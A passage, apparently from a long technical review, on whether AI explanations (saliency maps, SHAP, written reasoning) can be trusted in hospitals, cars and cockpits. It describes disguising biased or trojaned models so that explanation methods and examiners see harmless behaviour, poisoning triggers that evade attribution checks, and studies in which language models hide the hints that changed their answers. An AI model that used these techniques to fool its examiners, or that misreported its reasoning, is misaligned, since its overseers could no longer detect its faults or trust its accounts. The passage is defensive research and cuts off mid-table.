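| Network | Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an older convolutional network | 52.8 | 49.9 |
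| ViT-B16, a vision transformer | 109.3 | 56.3 |

On the convolutional network, the attack was barely more effective than noise. On the transformer, a more recent design, it was about twice as effective as noise, and the model's confidence in its prediction changed by about 2.4 per cent on average. Pesce and colleagues note that transformers' predictions tend to resist noise better than those of convolutional networks, but that their explanations do not seem to share this resistance. They measure whether a map has changed, not whether the attacker can choose the new one, so the earlier attacks remain more dangerous when the attacker has the model's weights.

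### Measuring stability

The strict condition for stability, that an explanation may change by no more than L times the change in the input, also supplies a measure. The tester finds the largest ratio near the input of interest:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

We can compare three attributions for the temperature controller at the two points. The smoothed gradient is computed with SmoothGrad, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Shapley values use a baseline of (0, 0).

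| Attribution | x and y at (1.00, 0.99) | x and y at (1.00, 1.01) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 71 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.8 |

The ratio is useful for comparing methods on the same model and inputs. Its size depends on the units of the readings, so 71 can't be judged good or bad on its own.

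A related measure, sensitivity, drops the division. As Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, describe it, a tester collects the training examples within a distance ρ of the input that have the same predicted class, and reports the largest difference in attributions:

μ(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Some testers measure how much an explanation changes by comparing feature rankings, using the overlap of the top features or the rank correlation. The maximum change matters for security because an attacker will look for the worst case, while the average change is the better guide for ordinary sensor noise.

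Some measures compare inputs that are not close at all. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, average the cosine similarity of SHAP values over N pairs of texts with the same label:

ESS = (1/N) Σ φ(x₁)·φ(x₂) / (‖φ(x₁)‖ ‖φ(x₂)‖)

A score near 1 means that the model's attributions follow the same pattern across the class. Sakib and colleagues caution that noise in SHAP itself also affects the score. A more serious problem for safety systems is that one output can have several legitimate causes. A shutdown system may trip because of high pressure on Monday and high temperature on Tuesday. Faithful attributions to pressure and temperature could be (0.9, 0) on Monday and (0, 0.9) on Tuesday, which have a cosine similarity of 0. Sakib and colleagues would interpret this score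 as inconsistent reasoning, even though the system correctly tripped both times.

### When an explanation ought to change

The controller's gradient changed because the controller had switched from one thermometer to the other. An engineer who wants to know which thermometer is in control needs to see that change. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own attack, arguing that the saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both inputs and that the network is fragile, not the map. On this view, a method that gave the same map before and after the attack would fail to show that the sensitivity had changed.

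The objection holds for infinitesimal changes, but few users care about those. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient gives y an attribution of zero, yet raising y by 0.05 would raise the output by 0.04. If the thermometers are accurate only to within 0.05, an operator who reads the zero as "y does not matter" is mistaken, and the smoothed gradient, which splits the attribution almost equally, is more useful. How stable an explanation should be therefore depends on what size of change its reader needs to know about.

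Kiourti and colleagues take up the objection from another side. Existing measures treat two images as similar if they look alike, but the network may not treat them alike. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85 per cent. Blaming the explanation method for changing its map on such images confuses a weakness of the network with a weakness of the method. They therefore count an image x̃ as similar to x only if the network's score F for the predicted class is also close, and take the average difference in attributions:

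OSR(x) = E ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖, where |F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

To find such images, they trained a small image generator for each input, which took about 46 seconds for a tiny picture and three minutes for a chest X-ray. They then compared well-trained networks with versions they had deliberately left half-trained. The sensitivity measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two, while OSR ranked them in the same order for both.

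A consistent ranking helps in comparing explanation methods, but consistency does not show that the ranking is correct. Similar scores also do not imply similar reasoning. The two thermometer readings are close together and produce nearly the same output, so the definition counts them as similar and penalises the gradient for a change that really happened. Kiourti and colleagues also set a loose limit of δ = 5 in their experiments. A shift of that size multiplies the odds of a class by almost 150 if the other scores stay the same. OSR is an average over generated images, so a method could score well and still fail on the one image an attacker has prepared.

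They also found that SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but last for fidelity, which they measured with a removal test. Integrated Gradients did poorly on robustness but better on fidelity. A manufacturer who chose a method for its robustness score alone might therefore get explanations that reveal little about the model.

### Altering the model

LIME and Kernel SHAP learn about a model by running it on altered copies of an input, many of which could never occur in practice. A developer can therefore change the explanation by changing only the model's behaviour on impossible inputs. For the obstacle alarm, suppose again that the radar detects everything the camera detects, so that the camera never fires alone. Call the alarm's score in that impossible case q. With both sensors on and the all-off baseline, the Shapley values are

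radar: 0.6 − q/2  camera: 0.3 + q/2

In the original alarm, q is 0.4, which gives values of 0.4 for radar and 0.5 for the camera. A manufacturer who wanted to play down the alarm's reliance on radar could set q to 1.0. This would change the values to 0.1 for radar and 0.8 for the camera without changing how the alarm behaves on any real road.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, automated this trick. They started with a classifier that decided by race or sex alone, and trained a detector to tell real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP would make. The finished model e combines the biased classifier f with a harmless one, ψ:

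e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

A biased classifier can be disguised so that it still makes biased decisions about real people but returns mostly harmless ones when the explanation method queries it. On records of 6,172 criminal defendants, the biased classifier labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Once the classifier was disguised, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.

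The disguise worked less well against SHAP. It displaced race from first place for 84 per cent of the defendants when one irrelevant feature served as a decoy, and for 67 per cent when there were two. It also altered the decisions, because the detector misclassified some real records as artificial. The disguised model made the same decision as the biased one for 91 per cent of the defendants, and for only 75 and 80 per cent of cases in two other datasets. The LIME version made the same decision in every case. A developer who used the SHAP disguise on a safety function would risk making it less reliable.

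The disguise works only if the detector can recognise artificial inputs. When Slack and colleagues used poor detectors, both LIME and SHAP identified race as the most important feature. Changing LIME's distance setting or the number of SHAP's reference points did not help the examiner. Switching methods sometimes did, because disguises built for LIME did not work against SHAP.

A developer can also mislead gradient methods, which do not use altered copies of the input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves this for cases where realistic inputs fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. The developer can then freely choose the model's derivatives at right angles to that surface without changing any output on it. For example, if x and y are readings from two thermometers that always agree, the formulas x, y and 3x − 2y produce the same output,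 but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2).

An attacker could combine such a disguise with a trojan. The model would give the attacker's answer when an ordinary picture contained the intact trigger. When LIME greyed out patches of the picture, the detector would send the altered copies to a harmless classifier. To disguise a gradient map, the attacker could train the network with a penalty for any difference between its maps for the same picture with and without the trigger. Engineers investigating the wrong answer would then see a normal explanation. If someone tampered with the model during an update, comparing it with the previous version may reveal the trigger, as comparison with a clean network did in the trojan-finding contest.

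### Choosing the explanation

An explanation can be changed without tampering if several legitimate ones are available. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the best system, from adversarial ones, in which the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. Their main example is a bank that must tell an applicant why it refused a loan and benefits most from an explanation the applicant cannot contest.

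They identify four things that the provider controls: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model, and the reference data. Four popular methods gave clearly different attributions for the same person and model. On a standard set of credit records, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations, and no principle determines which one to give. The choice of model matters even when performance is similar. On medical records about diabetes, a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On breast cancer data, the linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement, and the random forest had none.

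*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) similarly concludes that explanations from classifiers built on different measures of distance between data points may not be interchangeable, even when the classifiers perform about equally well.

A provider who tries many set-ups is likely to find one that gives a favourable result. Suppose an embarrassing feature ranks among the top three in 70 per cent of reasonable set-ups. If the provider tries ten and their results are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that at least one leaves the feature out of the top three. The chance is lower if the set-ups are related, but the provider can try more of them, and the recipient sees only the last one.

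Bordt and colleagues conclude from this that post-hoc explanations cannot be used to hold a provider to account. An examiner would have to query the model even to check that the explanations relate to it, and with that access could test directly for the suspected fault. The defendants' case supports this conclusion, because a count of real decisions by race would have shown that the disguised model labelled all African-American defendants high-risk and nobody else, whatever LIME reported.

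The argument assumes opposed interests, which are only sometimes present in safety work. An aircraft maker and its regulator both want to avoid crashes. Bordt and colleagues themselves treat medical decision support as largely cooperative, since the company works closely with the doctors. But interests can change while the system stays the same. A supplier that shares every doubt with a hospital during development has reasons to be less open when it bids for the contract, and stronger reasons after a patient has died.

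They also hold that no explanation is the only correct one. This is true for a loose question such as "why did the alarm sound?", but much less true once the baseline, method and model are fixed. For example, the obstacle alarm has only one correct pair of Shapley values for each baseline. If an authority sets these choices before the provider sees any results, the provider loses most of its freedom to choose among explanations. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, including what counts as an absent feature and which reference the attribution uses. If the provider completed the checklist after seeing the results, it would disclose its choices but could still pick the ones that suited it. The provider also still chooses the shape of the model, so the authority would need to guard against disguised models.

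The claim that query access makes explanations redundant is too strong for systems with complex inputs. A loan examiner knows in advance to look for discrimination by race or sex, but someone examining a pedestrian detector may not know what to look for. Heat maps have sometimes pointed to a possible problem, as with the source tag on the horse photographs. Bordt and colleagues allow for this, accepting that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods as long as the examiner designs and runs them. Their evidence comes from tables of data about people, and they note that nobody had yet studied whether inherently interpretable models work better when the parties have opposing interests.

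### Defences and what they cost

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that one can undo many input attacks by rounding off the network's corners when computing the explanation. They replace each ReLU with a smooth curve,

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

and leave the network that makes the decision alone. They prove that the gradient's direction can change by at most βC times the distance moved between inputs with the same output, where C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β therefore gives a tighter limit. In the temperature controller, β = 10 brings the stability ratio down from 71 to 3.5, and β = 1, close to the value they recommend, brings it down to 0.35.

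This defence takes a single forward and backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad gives comparable protection but needs a pass for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 of them. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, 50 take a second, which is acceptable at a hospital bedside but too slow for a display that a driver must read at once. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still target either method, though such attacks are much less effective. Both methods also explain a smoother function than the one that produced the decision, and SmoothGrad's low fidelity suggests that the loss of fidelity from smoothing can be large.

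An examiner can counter disguised models by running the explanation method only on realistic inputs, so that the detector has no unrealistic ones to detect. This requires estimating how all the features vary together, which is hard when there are many. It can also attribute influence to a feature that the model does not use, as happened with lifting ability in the removals firm's model. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the attack on LIME and SHAP.

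Other precautions require access more than computing time. An examiner who can read the source code can find a crude disguise, such as a separate detector that routes inputs to a second classifier. Without the code, the examiner can still run several explanation methods and keep the list secret until the model is final, because the disguises worked best against the method the developer had built them to fool. Comparing decisions on matched real cases is better still, because a disguised model must still make the decisions its developer wants on real cases.

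### Hospitals, cars and cockpits

These experiments used photographs, X-rays and records about people, so judging the threat to a particular safety-critical system takes some inference.

An attack on inputs is most plausible in a hospital. Image files pass through several computers before a clinician sees them, and the clinician may act on the heat map. Ghorbani and colleagues mention a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. An attack that moved the map would leave the diagnosis unchanged, so a monitor that checked only the software's diagnoses would not detect it. Still, anyone able to alter the file could often change the diagnosis instead, and would need an unusual motive to target the explanation. The hospital can easily protect itself by recomputing doubtful explanations from the scanner's original file. It has more reason to worry about the supplier's choice of explanation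 method, which it rarely sees.

An attacker would gain little by falsifying the explanation for a correct decision in a moving car, because the driver has no time to study it. Someone who could alter the camera's images would do more damage by making the car miss a pedestrian. There is more reason to falsify an explanation after a crash, when the manufacturer may have the recordings, the software and an interest in the outcome. Investigators should then compute their own explanations from a protected recording. A model that behaves differently under examination is also a realistic concern in this industry, since Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

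Outsiders have the least access to a cockpit, where tampering with a sensor feed would be difficult and the authority examines the software before approving it. The more likely problem is that the supplier will select favourable explanations to show the authority, which can counter this by fixing the method and baseline in advance. The instability that attackers exploit can also confuse a pilot when there is no attacker. If a warning depends on the higher of two sensors that nearly agree, ordinary noise could make a gradient-based display switch between "left sensor" and "right sensor" several times a second. The designer can prevent this by having the display name both sensors whenever their readings differ by less than the noise.

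## Do explanations hold up in unfamiliar conditions?

An explanation can also go wrong without tampering, when conditions have changed since engineers tested the system. Camera lenses get dirty, hospitals replace their scanners, and cars drive through thicker fog than their designers planned for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines a covariate shift as a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the right answer to each input the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change, as when an authority gives an old road sign a new meaning.

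A system can receive unfamiliar inputs even within its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the detector to learn it.

The model can change too. To run it on weaker hardware, engineers may delete its smallest weights or store its weights less precisely. An explanation they tested on the full model may not describe the compressed one.

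Operators are most likely to want an explanation when the system surprises them, which happens more often in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose explanations are faithful in 95 per cent of ordinary cases and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and 2 per cent of cases are unfamiliar. Then 94 per cent of all explanations are faithful. But if operators consult the explanation in 5 per cent of ordinary cases and 80 per cent of unfamiliar ones, only 86 per cent of the explanations they read are faithful.

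Many explanation methods also depend on data from ordinary conditions. For example, an engine monitor might compute SHAP values against average readings from summer flights. On a winter flight, air temperature could get a large attribution simply because the day is cold, which could distract the pilot from the vibration reading that set off the warning.

### Separating three failures

Suppose mud gets on the lens of a car's pedestrian detector. If the detector classifies the mud as a person and the saliency map highlights the mud, the prediction is wrong but the explanation is faithful. An engineer can use the map to find the fault.

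In fog, a detector might correctly report a pedestrian while its saliency map highlights an empty stretch of road. Only the explanation is wrong, but it can still cause harm if it leads an operator to override the correct output or an investigator to look for the wrong cause.

The most dangerous case is when the detector and its explanation both fail but the explanation still looks convincing. For example, the detector might report a clear road because mud has blurred a cyclist, while the explanation highlights the lane markings, so the operator would see nothing suspicious on the display.

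### A test protocol

To tell these failures apart, testers have to measure accuracy and faithfulness separately as conditions get worse. They can take shifts such as fog, darkness, dirt and sensor noise from the operational design domain, and grade each one from ordinary conditions to somewhat beyond the permitted limit. If they apply every grade to the same recorded scenes, only the condition changes. The tests should use the model as it will run in service, including any compression.

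Testers can check faithfulness with a removal test. A map passes if covering its highest-ranked region changes the model's score more than covering a random region of the same size, so a random map would pass about half the time. The table gives invented results for a pedestrian detector that may operate in visibility down to 100 metres.

| Visibility | Correct outputs | Maps that pass the faithfulness test | Maps that reviewers find sensible |
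|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| 400 m | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 200 m | 93% | 71% | 88% |
| 100 m | 81% | 48% | 86% |
| 50 m | 60% | 45% | 85% |

At 200 metres the detector still works well, but its maps are much less faithful. At 100 metres the maps are no better than random, yet reviewers still find most of them sensible. The manufacturer might allow the detector to operate down to 200 metres but switch off the maps below 400.

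Testers need to measure the map's faithfulness again at each grade of fog, not just check whether the map stays the same. If fog hides a pedestrian's legs, for example, a faithful map should move to the head and shoulders. Testers should also fill covered regions with foggy background from the same image instead of plain grey. They should report results for correct and incorrect outputs separately, because a good average can hide unfaithful maps for the errors.

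### The separation theorem

This protocol cannot reveal a fault that depends on a condition missing from the tests. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that two models can match on every measure of their predictions in testing and still differ greatly in what they rely on and how they behave once deployed.

A small example contains the whole proof. A chemical plant's shutdown system receives the pressure p and temperature t, each scaled from 0 to 1. A third input, v, is 1 when the plant runs on emergency power and 0 otherwise. The system shuts the plant down if its score is above zero. The two models are

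sound: 3p + 4t − 5  compromised: 3p + 4t − 5 − 12v

| Pressure | Temperature | Emergency power | Sound model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.4, keeps running | −2.4, keeps running |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, shuts down | 2, shuts down |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, shuts down | −10, keeps running |

The plant never ran on emergency power while engineers were collecting test data, so v was zero in every test. This removes the last term of the compromised model, so both models give identical scores. Accuracy, calibration (how well the stated probabilities match actual frequencies) and any other figure calculated from the inputs, correct answers and outputs must also be identical. A test that uses only such figures will flag the compromised model exactly as often as the sound one, which is no better than chance.

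The models' weights do differ. Shakhovska and colleagues compare a model's profile of influences, φ, with a trusted reference, φ₀:

F = φ·φ₀ / (‖φ‖ ‖φ₀‖)  and  S = 1 − F

F is called fidelity, and S is called stability drift. If the profiles use the sizes of the weights, they are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12), so F is 25/(5 × 13), or about 0.38, and S is about 0.62. F approaches 0 as the size of the weight on v increases.

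On emergency power, the compromised model's highest score is −10, so it can never shut the plant down. Suppose the sound model is always right and half of the cases on emergency power are dangerous. If a share q of all cases occur on emergency power, the compromised model's accuracy is q/2 lower than the sound model's. One can therefore construct a pair of models with any fidelity gap below 1 and any loss of accuracy below one half, as the theorem states.

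Shakhovska and colleagues checked the result on simulated data by adding an extra input, set to zero, and giving it a weight of 8 in one of two models. In testing, both models had an accuracy of 0.824 and a calibration error of 0.020. The compromised model's fidelity was 0.19, and its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 once they switched the extra input on. The result also held approximately when that input varied slightly during testing.

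This existence proof shows that such pairs are possible, not that they are common. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the fault requires access to the model's structure, so someone without that access cannot rule out the fault before deployment. They suggest audits at the supplier or placing the weights in escrow.

That conclusion is too strong for the shutdown system. A tester who set v to 1 and ran the model would see the fault at once, without reading any weights. The theorem doesn't cover this test because it assumes all test cases come from the original test conditions. Access to the internals matters more when there are too many possibilities to try, such as every rare phrase that might trigger a language model.

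Access to the model's internals does not always reveal a fault either. In every test of the shutdown system, v equals its natural baseline of zero, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients would both give v an attribution of zero. The weight on v and the gradient both reveal the fault. But if the compromised model subtracted 12 only when v exceeded 0.5, the gradient at zero would not reveal it.

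### Drift, scarcity, poisoning and compression

Shakhovska and colleagues apply the theorem by defining a competence envelope, the set of operating conditions in which predictions and explanations both meet a limit. They judge predictions by conformal coverage. A conformal method gives a set of possible answers, sized using calibration data to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, here 90 per cent. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set actually includes the right answer. The envelope requires coverage of at least 0.88 and an S of at most 0.20.

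Their main experiments did not use safety-critical systems. In one, they trained a linear model to predict which messages people would forward widely, using January's messages from 11 Telegram channels that report on war. They then varied the number of training messages and tested the model on messages from later months.

| Test month | Training messages | Accuracy | Coverage | S | Within the envelope? |
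|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,000 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.13 | Yes |
| January | 300 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.33 | No, S too high |
| May | 4,000 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.13 | No, coverage too low |
| May | 300 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.33 | No, both fail |

Coverage fell over the months, and S rose when training data was scarce. Reddit posts about climate from 2019 to 2023 showed the same pattern. Shakhovska and colleagues take this as evidence that neither check can replace the other.

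The evidence is weaker than it looks because S came from the weights of a model trained only on January's messages, so it could not change from month to month. The drift experiment shows that the predictions failed, but it does not test whether the explanations would fail too.

S measures change in the model, so a high S does not mean that an explanation is unfaithful. For this linear model the attributions were exact, and they summed to the output to within rounding error. A model trained on 300 messages relied on different letter sequences from the reference model, and its attributions correctly reflected this. An engineer could also have noticed the problem from the fall in accuracy, although coverage remained acceptable.

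In the poisoning test, the researchers planted a rare cue in some of the widely forwarded training messages, then added it to other messages to make the model rate them as widely forwarded too. Attack success is the share of those messages that the model wrongly rated this way.

| Share of widely forwarded messages poisoned | Validation accuracy | Coverage | S | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
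| 0% | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.098 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.150 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.177 | 0.88 |

Coverage stayed at about 0.90 while attack success reached 0.88. S rose with the attack but never reached its limit of 0.20, so the poisoned model would have passed the envelope's check. S had barely changed by the time attack success had more than doubled. The individual attributions were more informative than the total, since the cue accounted for half of the 20 largest increases. Accuracy rose by 16 points because the validation messages also contained the cue, and an unexplained gain of that size might have prompted an engineer to investigate.

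The explanation check failed entirely on a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. Poisoning a fifth of the messages in one class raised attack success to 0.99, while coverage on clean text stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. The researchers computed Integrated Gradients on the same clean text, which never contained the trigger, and the attributions did not reveal it either. They acknowledge this limit. They ran the test only once at each poisoning level.

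S was more useful for compression. Deleting the smallest 70 per cent of the linear model's weights raised S to 0.26, while coverage was still 0.88, exactly at its limit. Coverage failed only when 85 per cent or more of the weights were deleted. An engineer compressing a model already has the full version to use as a reference.

A trustworthy reference model is harder to find in other uses. If the reference model recognises horses by a source tag, another model with the same fault will have an S near zero, while a corrected model will look suspicious. The paper is a preprint, so other researchers still need to examine its methods and repeat the experiments on safety-critical systems.

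### Explanations of a network's internals

Some explanations describe a network's internal activity instead of its inputs. A sparse autoencoder, one of the tools that auditors used to search for a language model's hidden objective, learns a dictionary of directions and describes the activity as a combination of a few of them:

ĥ = Wz + b

Here ĥ approximates the activity, W is the dictionary, z gives the strength of each feature and b is a constant. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a dictionary can go out of date, because unfamiliar inputs can make the network use different directions from those in the dictionary's training data.

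As a simple case, suppose that nearly all the activity lies along one direction and that the dictionary contains only that direction. If the activity turns by an angle θ, the dictionary misses a share sin²θ of it, which is 25 per cent at 30 degrees and 75 per cent at 60 degrees. For several directions, Lim and colleagues define the "faithfulness gap" as

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

where each Π projects activity onto one set of main directions. They prove that the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of Δ², provided the main directions are clearly stronger than the rest. In a small network, the gap and the reconstruction error both grew as they made the inputs less familiar.

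Their repair first rotates the dictionary towards the new directions, then adjusts it to reconstruct the new activity. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled samples of that activity and takes less than three seconds on the two main language models they tested. To measure faithfulness, they removed the 32 most important features and recorded how far the model's score fell. A larger fall counted as greater faithfulness. The results below are for GPT-2, an older language model, on prompts designed to provoke false statements.

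| Dictionary | Gap | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Adjusted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and adjusted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The complete repair worked best, but closing the gap by rotation alone made the explanations worse, so the gap is a poor measure of faithfulness by itself. On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the improvement was tiny, from 0.789 to 0.794. The main comparisons cover only unfamiliar text, so they show how much the repair helped but not how much faithfulness the original dictionary had lost.

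The repair needs samples from the new conditions, so it cannot help with the first unfamiliar input a system receives. Each feature still responds to the same inputs afterwards, but its effect on the output may change. If engineers had labelled a feature "pedestrian", they would need to check that label again.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Even a faithful explanation does not show whether the model has learned enough about the kind of input it was given. Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some use signals from the model itself, such as the highest probability it assigns to any class. Others use a separate model, such as one that tries to reconstruct the input and usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly.

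A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can help an operator decide when to distrust an explanation. Explanations can also help an engineer judge whether the unfamiliar part of an input affected the model's decision. For instance, if the detector flags a bus because of a new advertisement, the engineer can cover the advertisement and run the model again to see whether the braking decision changes.

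A model's confidence can be a poor way to detect corrupted inputs. Shakhovska and colleagues combined predictions from text with predictions from other data about Reddit posts, then corrupted the text. Giving more weight to the more confident prediction was no better than simple averaging, with an error rate of 45 per cent, because the predictions from corrupted text remained confident. Giving less weight to inputs that had drifted reduced the error to 31 per cent. Shakhovska and colleagues claim that this method does no harm in normal conditions, but in their results the error rose from 23 to 25 per cent on the uncorrupted Reddit data.

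False alarms limit how useful a detector is. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting both a required detection rate and a permitted false-alarm rate. Suppose that one camera image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of ordinary images. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. At ten images a second, it would raise about 30 false alarms a minute, so the designer would have to require several warnings in a row or accept a lower detection rate.

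### Changes in explanations as an alarm

The data can shift without showing up in any single input. For example, if the radar and camera of the obstacle alarm each detect something half the time, independently of each other, both do so in 25 per cent of cases. If they start to detect things only together, this rises to 50 per cent, although each sensor still detects something half the time. With the all-off baseline, the average Shapley value rises from 0.15 to 0.20 for the radar and from 0.20 to 0.25 for the camera, so monitoring the attributions would reveal the change.

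*Explanation Shift* (2022) reports a similar experiment with 50,000 simulated cases before the shift and 50,000 after it. The correlation between two inputs changed from 0 to 0.2, and the correct output was their product plus a little noise. Tests on each input separately did not detect the shift, but tests on the SHAP values did. However, an engineer could also have detected it by measuring the correlation directly. With the obstacle alarm, noticing that it was sounding twice as often would be enough.

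Researchers have tried using saliency maps to warn of failures in self-driving cars. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second model to predict a steering network's errors from its saliency maps. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes a later system, ThirdEye, which turns attention maps into a suspicion score without needing examples of errors. These warning systems are worthwhile only if they catch failures that simpler ones miss.

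Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) made this comparison in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* for monitors that read a network's internal activity, which many explanations are also based on. One driving network mapped the lanes, and another planned the car's path. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success.

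| Task | Monitor using internal activity | Monitor using outputs or visible state |
|---|---|---|
| Lane map | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Planned path | 0.868 | 0.924 |

The simpler monitor for the lane map used only the predicted lanes, while the one for the path used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. Adding internal activity to either monitor brought no clear improvement. Advani and colleagues also found no clear improvement for path failures that depended on information hidden from the simpler monitor, such as the distance to other road users.

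This is consistent with the separation theorem, because these monitors had learned from examples of ordinary failures, while the theorem concerns a fault that never appears in testing. But it means that the ability to predict failures from a network's internals does not by itself justify the extra access.

Shakhovska and colleagues also propose a monitor that combines input drift, S and the model's uncertainty. They report that it tracked the rise in errors, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. But the figures in their supplement come from uncertainty alone and cover only five periods per dataset. On Telegram, the monitor's reading stopped rising after March while the error rate climbed from 28 to 35 per cent. Since S stayed constant throughout, this experiment gives no evidence that changes in explanations can warn of failure.

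Attribution alarms are most useful when the reasons for a system's outputs change but the outputs do not. A plant's shutdown system might trip as often as before, but because of high temperature instead of high pressure. An attribution alarm would flag this, and engineers could check whether the process had changed or a thermometer had drifted. Before relying on such an alarm, they should replay past faults through it and count how many it catches that ordinary checks on inputs and outputs miss.

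## Can a system's own account of its reasons be trusted?

Many newer systems contain a language model that writes explanations. A clinical language model names a diagnosis and adds a paragraph supporting it. In cars, vision-language-action models receive camera images, write a few words about the scene, and then output a path to drive.

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA describes a model of this kind. It uses camera images and the car's recent motion to write a short explanation, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. It then computes a path for about the next six seconds, with the text as one of its inputs. NVIDIA wanted the text to improve the driving as well as explain it. On difficult recorded scenes, the version that wrote reasons predicted the recorded car's path 12 per cent more accurately than a version that output only paths. Writing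 the text took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each path.

A system's written account of its reasons is much easier to read than an attribution. A heat map may highlight a pedestrian without showing whether the network treated her as waiting or crossing. A sentence can name the pedestrian, the traffic rule and the intended manoeuvre. The system also writes it before the car acts, so other software can check it and a recorder can store it.

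A written reason lacks the fixed link to the model that an attribution gets from its formula. To produce training examples for Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA had people and another AI model, GPT-5, review recordings and write down why the car acted as it did. Alpamayo-R1 therefore learned to write the reason an observer would give for a manoeuvre, which may differ from what produced its own path. Because a fluent reason can lead people to trust even a wrong answer, engineers have to test the text against the model.

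### Adding a hint

In the hint test, researchers ask a system the same question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They keep the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option and count how many of the system's written accounts mention the hint. If 200 answers switch and 50 accounts mention the hint, the rate is 25 per cent. The other 150 accounts leave out something that probably changed the answer.

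Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning did not mention it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, even though their answers depended on one.

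In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate honesty. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

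Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched their answers to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. That rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and varied almost as much depending on which hint was used.

| Content of the hint | Answers that switched | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
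|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

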